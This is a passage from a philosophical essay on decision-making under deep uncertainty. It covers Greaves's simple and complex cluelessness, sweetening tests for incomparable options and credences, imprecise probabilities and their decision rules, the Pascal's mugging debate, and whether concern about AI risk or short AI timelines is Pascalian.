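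She also denies that the actual good and bad effects cancel. Suppose a walker tosses a coin before every step and goes forward on heads and back on tails. The walker's average position is the starting point, but the typical distance from it grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. Centuries of good and bad effects are similarly unlikely to leave a net total smaller in size than the value of one safe crossing. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

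The expected effects are another matter. One possible story is that helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century and not helping does not. Its counterpart is that not helping leads to the dictator and helping does not. Let *d* be the harm the dictator would do and *q* the credence in each story. Their combined contribution to the expected value of helping, compared with not helping, is:

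(*q* × −*d*) + (*q* × *d*) = 0

The two terms cancel however large *d* is. If every story about unforeseeable effects has an exact counterpart like this, only the foreseeable effects are left, and the safe crossing determines what to do. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it doesn't prevent us from acting well.

Lenman had anticipated this move and objects that the two stories get the same *q* only if some principle of indifference is true. He rejects the principle because the possibilities can be partitioned in several ways, which yield different probabilities. Greaves answers that these paradoxes refute only an unrestricted version. Medical statisticians, for example, usually start with a "flat" prior, which is an indifference assumption, and a patient who rejected all such assumptions would have no grounds for believing a test result. She admits that nobody knows how to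 state the right restriction in general, and relies on the intuition that exact counterparts deserve equal credence. The intuition is fairly safe here because exchanging the two acts pairs each story with exactly one other, which leaves much less room for rival partitions than there is with a shelf of books.

### Malaria nets and complex cluelessness

Some acts have no such counterparts. Greaves describes a second situation, complex cluelessness, which arises between two acts when three conditions hold:

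1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first act would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are also some reasons to think that those of the second act would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes free insecticide-treated bednets. In lecture slides on the same argument, she supposes that $3,000 saves the life of one child under five. If the child lives for another 60 years in good health, each of those years costs the donor only about $50. The evidence for the effect of nets on malaria is fairly robust, and charity evaluators base their rankings on it.

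But saving a child has other effects. The population is larger by one for those 60 years, and the child may later have children. Parents may also have fewer children once they expect more of them to survive, so the population could end up larger or smaller in the long run. A larger population could be bad if the world is overcrowded or good if it is underpopulated. Citizens may put less pressure on their government to provide healthcare if foreign donors already pay for it. Changes in national wealth could affect the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks that these effects together almost certainly outweigh the 60 years of healthy life, and that nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall, perhaps not even in expectation.

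This case is asymmetric even though there are arguments on both sides, because the arguments rest on different facts. Swapping "moving" and "not moving" turns a story in which moving a hand to the left sets off a hurricane into the opposing story. No such swap turns the argument that the world has too many people into the argument that it has too few. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires a credence of 1/2 in a proposition just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

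She suggests that people in this position might have imprecise credences, meaning that a set of probability functions represents their beliefs rather than a single one. Some functions in the donor's set would favour buying nets and others would not, so what the donor may do depends on the decision rule for such sets. She also takes seriously the sceptical view that a rational donor should just settle on precise credences and act on them. The three conditions hold for many everyday choices, such as whether to take a job, have children or give up caffeine, and most people make these without feeling paralysed.

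### A test for telling equality from incomparability

An undecided person may not know which kind of indecision they have. Philosophers who study choice have a test for this. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, illustrates it with Ruth Chang's example of someone who has no preference between a career in law and one in philosophy. If this person were perfectly indifferent, a small improvement to one career, such as a slightly higher salary, would settle the choice. If they are still undecided after that, they were not indifferent. They had no fixed rate for trading money and prestige against intellectual freedom.

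Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls such an improvement a sweetening. He describes a person who has no preference between A and B, prefers a sweetened A+ to A, and still has no preference between A+ and B. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, gives the example of a skiing holiday in the Alps and a beach holiday. Adding $20 to the skiing trip improves it but does not make it better than the beach holiday. But if the choice were between two identical skiing trips, anyone who likes money would take the one with the $20.

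These tests concern preferences, but a wager also requires comparing credences. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, gives the example of a confused detective who knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, who also owned the gun and has a criminal record. But Smith has an alibi and Jones does not, Jones's footprints were at the scene, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective is not more confident that Smith did it than that Jones did, or vice versa. It then turns out that 69 eyewitnesses named Smith, not 68.

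Schoenfield thinks the detective may reasonably remain undecided. If the file had said 69 from the start, the detective would have been just as undecided, and the order in which the detective learns the facts should make no difference. By contrast, if someone believes a coin is fair, any evidence that it is slightly weighted towards heads should make them slightly more confident of heads than of tails.

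A set of probability functions can represent the detective's state of mind, but a single number cannot, because if neither of two numbers is greater, they are equal, and any increase in one makes it larger than the other. Suppose the functions in the detective's set assign Smith's guilt probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and the extra witness has a Bayes factor of 1.1 in favour of Smith's guilt. Updating every function moves the range to about 0.32–0.72. The detective has taken the witness into account, but some functions still favour Jones. Only a Bayes factor above 7/3 would raise the lowest probability above one half.

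The size of the sweetening matters, because enough evidence would settle the case against Smith, just as a million dollars would settle most choices of holiday. The test should therefore use the smallest reason that clearly favours one side.

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the usual conclusion from such cases depends on assuming that preferences must be transitive, so that someone who prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B must prefer A+ to B. Raleigh shows that we could just as well assume that any two options are comparable and conclude that transitivity fails. The holidays would then be equally good with or without the $20. This is a serious problem for using the test to prove that incomparable options exist. It matters less for credences, because equality between numbers is transitive, so anyone who stays undecided as the detective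 does still lacks a single precise credence.

Schoenfield has a different reservation. She holds that the evidence always supports some precise credence, but that people may fail to reach it because their ability to weigh evidence is limited. On her view, a perfect detective would know how to weigh the sixty-ninth witness. The test therefore shows whether a person can compare two hypotheses, but not whether a better judge could.

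### Four pairs under the test

Suppose archaeologists dig up a single ancient shrine with a pair of purple slippers carved over the door. This is very weak evidence for a god who demands purple slippers, but there is no evidence on the other side. Anyone who had given this god and its rival equal credence should now find this god very slightly more probable, because even weak evidence is enough to break a tie.

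**Christianity and a sceptic-favouring god.** A suitable sweetening here would be a newly discovered first-century letter that repeats one of the healing stories in the Gospels. It would support Christianity a little and do nothing for a god who saves only sceptics. Someone who could not weigh scripture against the moral argument before the discovery will probably still be unable to afterwards, in which case the two gods are incomparable for that person.

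Duncan's modest objection depends on this result. If the two gods had been exactly equally probable, the letter would have been enough to make everyone wager, given a large enough heaven. Duncan can resist only if the credences have no exact values to compare. Askell need not accept this, since she suspects that historical testimony already favours the gods who reward belief. The test applies only to people who are already undecided, and it cannot show that they should be undecided.

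Moving a hand left or right might start a chain of events that ends in a hurricane, and each possible chain has a counterpart for the other direction. If there were a penny within reach on the left, the choice would be easy. Nobody would leave it there for fear of a hurricane, or think that the possible hurricanes made the penny irrelevant. The donor who feels clueless about malaria nets is in a different position. If the nets became 1% cheaper, a donation would do slightly more direct good, but the donor would be as worried as before about its effects on population and politics.

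**Early and late transformative AI.** The result for this pair depends on the forecaster. Ord's distribution has a median of 2038, so it gives equal credence to arrival before and after that point. If a new AI system does slightly better than expected on a relevant test, a forecaster with such a distribution should move some credence to earlier dates, which breaks the tie. The reasons for expecting early and late arrival conflict, but the forecaster has already weighed them and arrived at exactly equal credences.

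Many people have not done this weighing. Someone who says that the chance of transformative AI by 2038 is "about even" may well say the same after one more good test result, which puts them in the detective's position. Exact equality is even rarer in the leverage argument, because it compares credence multiplied by leverage. Estimates of leverage are rough, so a person with a precise credence in early AI could still be unable to say which bet is better, and a small piece of evidence about dates would not help them decide.

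By this test, early and late AI often resemble Christianity and the sceptic-favouring god more than the slipper gods. The two pairs differ in how large a sweetening people can hope to find. If someone's credences in early AI range from 0.3 to 0.7 and leverage is the same on both sides, evidence with a Bayes factor above 7/3 settles whether early or late AI is more probable. Researchers can look for evidence of that strength, and each year without transformative AI also rules out some of the possible dates. In the religious case, a first-century letter would turn up only by luck, and people would still disagree about its Bayes factor.

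### Is the difference only one of degree?

Lok Lam Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that Greaves's distinction fails because apparently simple cases turn into complex ones. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Hearing such stories may make them more charitable as adults, and some may then give to the kind of charity whose effects left Greaves's donor clueless. Helping the old lady would then indirectly have all the uncertain effects of a donation to fight malaria.

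This story has no exact counterpart. A child could conceivably become less generous after hearing about a kind deed, but that is less plausible and would have to happen in some other way. Even helping on a Monday and helping on a Tuesday may not match. If people use social media more on Tuesdays, news of a kind deed done on a Tuesday will travel slightly further.

Greaves partly answers this by counting an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely, however improbable it is. A slight tendency for kindness to spread is therefore a foreseeable benefit of helping, and goes into the calculation along with the safe crossing. Her answer does not cover the later links in Yim's chain, where the extra generosity affects population and politics and the direction of the effect is again unclear.

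The objection shows that exact symmetry is rare outside examples philosophers have built for the purpose. It is weaker against the sweetening test, which can easily allow for degrees. The smallest reason that would settle a choice may be a penny, a sixty-ninth witness or a Bayes factor of 7/3, and the test needs no sharp line between simple and complex cases.

Exact symmetry is rare, and very large stakes make this more of a problem. For centuries purple dye was so expensive that it became a mark of emperors, so a god who demands purple might be slightly more likely than one who forbids it. In the bet on short timelines, where the differences in leverage are modest, so slight an asymmetry would make no practical difference. With a heaven as valuable as Duncan's H, it would be reason enough to buy the slippers. Anyone who offers a big enough prize could then exploit even the weakest evidence,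 perhaps including their own word that the prize exists.

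## Whether a bare claim counts as evidence: Pascal's mugging

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens an enormous harm and offers only his word as evidence. If his word makes the harm even slightly more likely, large enough stakes will justify giving in, and he can always threaten a larger harm. Philosophers disagree about whether the stranger's word is evidence at all.

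### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines someone who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (the simulated world in the film of that name) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is far larger than 3^^^3, which is itself a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that follows a strict version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's probability. But a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so a mugger can raise the stakes enormously while making the threat only slightly less probable. Such an AI might neglect everything on Earth because of a threat that most people would laugh at.

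Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days in return for the one he would lose with the wallet, and he hands it over because he is committed to maximising expected utility.

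The mugger's calculation leaves something out. It includes the chance of the reward if Pascal pays but ignores the chance that Pascal will receive the same reward if he refuses. In happy days, the expected gain from paying is:

(chance of reward if he pays − chance of reward if he refuses) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1

Paying is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of the reward by more than one in 1,000 quadrillion, which is 1% of the credence Pascal gave the mugger. Pascal is justified in keeping his wallet only if he thinks refusing is at least 99% as likely as paying to bring him the reward.

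### Many muggers

The philosophers Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, think Pascal can reasonably believe this. They rewrite the end of Bostrom's dialogue so that Pascal first tries other defences. In one, he gives larger promises smaller probabilities. If the mugger promises *x* days of bliss, Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at 1 in (1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise *x* days with a probability of 1/2ˣ.

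The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2ˣ of their colleagues are silently making the same promise. That number cancels the factor of 1/2ˣ, so every large value of *x* now adds almost a millionth of a day to the offer's expected value. Because there are infinitely many such values, the total has no limit. Pascal could choose probabilities that shrink faster, but his only reason would be that he wants to keep his wallet.

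A stranger then appears and suggests that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. Pascal had not considered this, but he sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. Like the many-gods objection, this reply adds a rival who rewards the opposite choice.

Hiller and Hasan turn this into a rule about possibilities that become "salient", meaning that a person has started to include them in the calculation. Someone may set aside a newly salient possibility if they realise that an equally likely counterpart they had overlooked cancels its expected value. The mugger tricks people by drawing attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice.

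The counterpart can be a different event. If the mugger takes the wallet home, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, and if Pascal keeps it, it might land in Pascal's. As far as anyone can tell, these are equally likely. Hiller and Hasan think that all the bizarre outcomes of paying and of refusing can be paired off in this way, at least from Pascal's point of view. They accept that if the two sets had different expected values, Pascal might have to take the offer.

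### How a promise can make a claim less credible

Bostrom's mugger admits that his word is not conclusive but insists that it must count at least a little in his favour. Hiller and Hasan deny this. By Bayes' theorem, the speech supports the mugger's claim only if people with magic powers are more likely to make such a speech than people without them. Someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need ten livres, while a swindler would. The Bayes factor may therefore be below one, in which case Pascal should believe in the mugger's powers less after the speech than before it.

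Hiller and Hasan give the formula without numbers, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose that before the mugger speaks, Pascal has a credence of one in a quadrillion that the mugger is a magician who rewards people for paying. He has the same credence that the mugger is a magician who rewards people for refusing, perhaps as a test of greed.

| Who the mugger is | Credence before the speech | Chance that he would make the speech | Credence after the speech |
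|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without powers | almost 1 | 1 in 100,000 | almost 1 |
| A magician who rewards payment | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| A magician who rewards refusal | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 quadrillion |

A magician who rewards payment is a tenth as likely to give the speech as someone without powers is (a Bayes factor of 1/10), so Pascal's credence in that magician falls to a tenth of what it was. But on these figures Pascal should still pay. Paying raises his chance of the reward by one in 20 quadrillion, and multiplying that by 1,000 quadrillion days gives an expected gain of 50 days. The speech makes both magicians less probable, but it lowers the probability of the one who rewards refusal by a larger factor.

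Hiller and Hasan therefore need to show both that a powerful being would not need a wallet and that the two magicians are about equally likely to make the speech. They claim that Pascal is no more likely to receive bliss by paying than by refusing, but this is much harder to defend than the claim that muggers are usually lying.

Readers of Yudkowsky's original post argued about the same point. One thought the mugger was as likely to kill people because he got the money as because he didn't, so the two chances would cancel. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that if the mugger is from outside the simulation, we can infer little about him from human habits, and if he is an ordinary human, he has already told an outrageous lie to get money. This greatly weakens his word as evidence. But as long as beings who make promises are even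 slightly more likely to keep them than to do the reverse, the Bayes factor between the two magicians stays above one.

### Car journeys, punches and a pint of beer

Hiller and Hasan think people should take some small risks into account. Their Pascal worries about driving because the greenhouse gases from one journey might make the world slightly worse. The gases might also make it better, but that is less likely, so the possible benefit doesn't cancel the possible harm, and he should count the harm.

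The mugger replies that any large risk can be divided into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these possibilities is as unlikely as the magic. Pascal steps back anyway. Moving away makes a punch less likely at every one of those instants and doesn't make any matching set of punches more likely. Hiller and Hasan therefore let people discount a possibility, however improbable, only if it has a counterpart.

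*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, replaces magic with research on human extinction, which makes the counterparts harder to find. A descendant of Pascal is drinking in a pub when a stranger asks him for a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague, and that the brewery also develops vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plague is real, so his credence in both is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early in any case, but that still leaves a tenth of a life saved in expectation, a large benefit for the price of a pint.

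The stranger then tells Pascal that every choice he makes is like this. If he drives to a shop near a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story in favour of going there. The shop has calm blue branding, and its rival has bright orange. His business might help the blue shop stay open, and a future leader who shops there might make fewer rash decisions. The stranger admires the story but points out that the two risks need not be equal just because both exist, and that any difference between them would decide where Pascal should shop.

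In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan say that their reply works against Balfour only where the tiny risks have symmetrical counterparts. They think at least some do, and so reject Balfour's conclusion, but they leave their reasons for another occasion. This gap is significant because the road accident and the soothing colour scheme, like the conflicting arguments about malaria nets, are not symmetrical in the way the two magicians are.

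### Would the chances ever balance exactly?

In Bostrom's version, the chances of a reward for paying and for refusing only have to agree to within 1%. If the mugger promises a million times as much, the chances have to agree to within one part in 100 million. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thinks they would never balance so precisely unless some mathematical rule forced them to. Even if saving and killing a vast number of people started out exactly equally probable, the mugger's promise to save them would not be exactly equally likely on both hypotheses.

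Hiller and Hasan can reply that credences describe what Pascal has reason to believe. The objective chances may differ, but he cannot know which is larger. This reply is plausible for offers that nobody has made, but less so once a mugger has made one, because the offer is a fact that may bear differently on the two sides.

The sweetening test shows how little evidence it takes to upset the balance. Suppose the mugger correctly guesses that the wallet holds 10 livres. This is weak evidence that he has unusual powers, and perhaps that he is sincere. Someone who had thought the two chances exactly equal would now have to pay if the promise were large enough. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that people refuse for some reason other than thinking the chances equal.

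The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in a comment on the 2007 post. If a single decision settles the fate of a billion people, only a few of them can be in a position to make it. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore think it very unlikely that they are one of those few, and less likely the more people the decision affects. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. A claim that someone can save *N* lives starts with a probability of about 1/*N*, so the expected number of lives saved is about 1 whatever *N* is, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

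The penalty may be too strong for any evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). When Pascal's successor refuses, the mugger tears open the sky in blue fire. The successor still refuses, because raising a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds would take a Bayes factor of a googolplex. No experience can provide a factor that large, because it would always be more likely that a brain malfunction had produced the experience.

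The same person must also reject physics that fits the evidence. For example, a colleague might find simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy but imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. If the equations were true, people alive today would have enormous influence, because they could prevent this by destroying themselves. The penalty therefore makes the equations too improbable to believe.

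The penalty is much easier to overcome for claims about the universe that astronomers can see. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. Someone who could have been anyone in that history had a prior probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸ of being one of those humans. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain around a million bits every second. Almost everything a person sees is far more likely if they live on Earth early in that history than if they live later. The calculation assumes that the world is as it appears, and it would change if most such experiences occurred in simulations.

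Evidence can also make the mugger worth paying without making him believable. Suppose the hole in the sky favours his claim by a Bayes factor of a billion. The probability that he is telling the truth rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, so the expected benefit of paying is a billion lives whatever *N* is. The person should hand over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this, and says that if the sky opened, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny prior, and would start again.

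With the leverage penalty, an offer's value depends on the strength of the evidence for it. A bare promise with a Bayes factor of 2 would be worth two expected lives, and one with a factor of 1/10 would be worth a tenth of a life. Five dollars for two lives would still be a bargain, so Yudkowsky adds the older penalty for complexity. He thinks the combination is the best proposal available but calls the problem wide open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends priors of this general kind but accepts that they may still favor some long shots and that evidence could overturn them.

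### Tiny probabilities and missing evidence

People often call an argument Pascalian just because it mentions a large payoff. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, gives the example of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. A supporter says it could add a thousand years to someone's life, and a critic replies that this is Pascal's wager. The critic has reasoned that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, and then assumed that it is. Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's wager fails because its probability really is tiny and because equally probable gods offer the opposite payoffs. He thinks neither is true of cryonics. Someone who thinks cryonics is much less likely to work than he does could still accept his point about the critic's reasoning.

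A tiny probability and a lack of evidence are separate problems, and a hypothesis can have one without the other.

| | Evidence supports the probability | No evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | A large asteroid hits Earth this century | A mugger rewards Pascal by magic |
| Ordinary probability | A trusted forecaster predicts a 50% chance of rain | A coin lands heads, when nobody knows whether it is fair |

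In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis argues that people regularly and sensibly take precautions against risks as small as one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has a fatal crash because of it. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. The chance of a planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that somebody is looking for such asteroids.

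The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the post, argues that even much smaller probabilities are acceptable if they rest on good evidence. If astronomers had a reliable statistical model showing that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would use that figure in an ordinary expected-value calculation. He worries about probabilities that are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis largely agrees, but would rather lower such estimates by an explicit amount than put them in a separate category.

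Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, tests the distinction with two offers that have the same expected value and similarly tiny odds. In one, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would give his pocket change to the warlord but not to the shifty man. Snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but consistent with everything people know about weather, whereas the magic would force them to abandon their best understanding of the world.

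Kaczmarek therefore thinks people may ignore an outcome that is possible only on theories they hardly believe. Under this rule, Pascal could ignore both magicians even if their chances differed. The rule permits him to refuse but does not require it, and it would not help against Balfour's grocery shops, where nothing outlandish happens.

### Is concern about AI Pascalian?

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan applies the point about tiny probabilities to AI. When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Brennan's own guess is perhaps 1%. Even 1% is an ordinary probability, about the share of people who speak Korean as their first language, and nobody needs a special theory to reason about a chance of that size. Brennan reserves the word "Pascalian"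 for arguments that multiply a chance of something like one in a sextillion by septillions of future lives.

One reader replied that the critics mean a different number, the tiny chance that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction lowers that chance, which makes the comparison with Pascal more apt. The reader agrees that a 10% risk of extinction would matter a great deal anyway. The objection is to the further claim that even the slightest reduction in that risk outweighs every other concern.

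The reply is right that these are different probabilities, but extinction risk makes a vast future very improbable only if the risk is close to 100%. A 50% risk only halves its probability. Critics need some other reason to think such a future is unlikely, such as doubts about whether people will ever settle other planets. Concern about AI also need not depend on that future. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. The bet on short timelines is even further from Pascal, because it requires neither a tiny probability nor an enormous difference in leverage.

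Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks that the usual accusation and the usual defence are both mistaken. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging, because the chance that handing over the wallet changes the outcome is tiny. So defenders of AI safety work have to show that the work has a reasonable chance of changing the outcome. Thornley thinks it does, because most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

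Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, assesses the whole effort instead of one person's share. Each extra dollar given to a large project that either succeeds or fails can only slightly raise its chance of success, and he thinks that is Pascalian only if the project as a whole is very unlikely to work. If 10,000 people together reduced the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, each person's average share would be about one in a million, which is roughly the scale of the risks that Lewis's pilots train for. Thornley's stranger fails both tests, since no amount of extra money would make his power over God's coin credible.

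A commenter on Thornley's post objected that work with a small chance of averting a catastrophe may also have a small chance of causing one. A larger probability would not solve this problem. The commenter thought that most people in AI safety believe some respected projects are increasing the danger, although they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone considering such work should weigh both chances. As with Pascal's wallet, the case for acting depends on the difference between them.

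## How much evidence is enough

Under the expected-value rule, how strong the evidence must be to justify a bet depends on how probable the rival hypotheses were beforehand and how bad each mistake would be. Weak evidence may be enough to decide between evenly balanced options, but a bet on a very improbable hypothesis may not be worth making even when the evidence for it is strong.

### Odds, stakes and the Bayes factor

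Let S and L be the hypotheses of short and long timelines, and assume that exactly one of them is true. Compared with its alternative, an act gains *a* if S is true and loses *b* if L is true. For someone with a credence of *p* in S, its expected gain is:

(*p* × *a*) − ((1 − *p*) × *b*)

The act is better when this is positive, so when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *a* gives *p*/(1 − *p*) > *b*/*a*. The left-hand side is the odds of S, and evidence multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor. The act is therefore favoured when:

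prior odds × Bayes factor > *b*/*a*

For example, suppose a person could do five units of good by aiming at short timelines if S is true, or one unit by aiming at long timelines if L is true. Their threshold is 1/5, so they should aim at short timelines if the odds of S are better than 1 to 5, a credence of about 17%. Duncan's inequality is nearly a special case of this rule because his two gods offer equal and enormous prizes. This makes *b*/*a* practically 1, so one should wager on the more probable god.

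| Prior odds of S | *b*/*a* | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | above 1 |
| 1:4 | 1/2 | above 2 |
| anywhere from 1:9 to 1:2 | 1/2 | above 4.5 for every credence to agree |

With even odds and equal stakes, any evidence for S is enough to favor betting on S. For example, someone might think two gods are exactly equally probable and then find a carving of purple slippers.

With prior odds of 1:4, the credence in S is 0.2. If the act gains two units when S is true and loses one when L is true, its expected value is (0.2 × 2) − (0.8 × 1) = −0.4, so the person should decline. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 2 raises the odds to 1:2, and the act breaks even. A factor of 3 instead raises them to 3:4, which makes the act worth about 0.29 units even though S is still less probable than L.

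Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of passing some test if S is true and a 30% chance if L is true. A pass has a Bayes factor of 2, which leaves this person exactly at the threshold. A failure has a 40% chance if S is true and a 70% chance if L is true, so its Bayes factor is 4/7. Anyone who counts a pass as evidence for short timelines should therefore count a failure as evidence against them.

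The Bayes factors of two pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis. Two such results with a Bayes factor of 3 each have a combined factor of 9. If the second result only repeats the first, the combined factor is still 3.

### When a range of credences disagrees

In the last row of the table, the person has imprecise credences, and their set of probability functions gives S probabilities from 0.1 to one third. The function with odds of 1:2 starts at the threshold. The one with odds of 1:9 passes it only if the Bayes factor is above 4.5, because 1/9 × 4.5 = 1/2. Any factor between 1 and 4.5 leaves some functions above the threshold and others below it. After evidence with a factor of 3, for instance, the probabilities run from 0.25 to 0.6, and the act's expected value from −0.25 to +0.8.

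Greaves considers three rules for what a person may do in this position.

| Rule | When an act is permitted | Advice when the functions disagree about two acts |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative has a higher expected value on every function | Both acts are permitted |
| Restrictive | No alternative has a higher expected value on any function | Neither act is permitted |
| Supervaluational | Definitely, if no alternative is better on any function; definitely not, if some alternative is better on each function; otherwise it is indeterminate | It is indeterminate whether either act is permitted |

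The liberal rule, better known as maximality, lets people choose any option unless they prefer another one to it. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces the rule to Amartya Sen in 1970 and presents it as a natural extension of maximising expected value.

Greaves doubts that the liberal rule explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. Under that rule, a clueless donor is in much the same position as Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. Most people in that position would happily pick one. The restrictive rule makes every choice wrong, but if every choice is equally wrong, the donor may as well pick at random, so Greaves finds this explanation shallow too. The supervaluational rule seems to her the most promising, because the donor wants to do what is permitted and there is no settled fact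 about what that is. She allows that the discomfort may have some other source.

None of the rules determines which act the person with the divided set should choose. They need stronger evidence, or a reason to exclude some of the functions they started with.

The philosopher Adam Elga has objected that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the objection with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and bet B does the reverse. If the set of credences in heads covers everything from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value runs from −10 to 15. The liberal rule therefore permits a person to refuse A and then B, even though taking both guarantees a profit of 5.

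Some philosophers reply that a suitable decision rule forbids refusing both bets, and others that refusing both is reasonable. Either way, the example is useful to a donor who is undecided about both a grant that helps only if AI comes early and one that helps only if it comes late. If the gains and losses are like those of Elga's bets, funding both grants does good whether AI comes early or late, so the donor does not have to settle the timeline first.

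Wider sets of credences require stronger evidence. With stakes of 1/2, lowering the least favourable odds from 1:9 to 1:99 raises the required Bayes factor from 4.5 to 49.5. If the set includes a credence of zero, no Bayes factor is large enough, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. In the extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia, someone whose credences cover the whole range from 0 to 1 will still have that range after any finite amount of evidence. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a fair description of complete ignorance and pointed out that a slightly narrower range can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard holds that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

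This matters for Pascal because, as Hájek and Jackson note, Hájek has argued that the wager fails if people may have a range of credences in God that includes zero. However many miracles such people witnessed, the credences in their range would never all favour wagering. The cause would be their starting point, and it would be misleading to blame weak evidence for God. Someone whose range of credences in early AI includes zero is just as immune to evidence about timelines.

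### The weight of evidence and its balance

Two people can have the same credence and very different amounts of evidence. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours a hypothesis, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. The balance determines the probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes said he was unsure how important the idea was, and he thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases.

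Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a second has never been tossed. A credence of 1/2 in heads is reasonable for both. Now each coin is tossed once and lands heads. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should raise their credence in heads to about 0.505 for the first coin and to 2/3 for the second.

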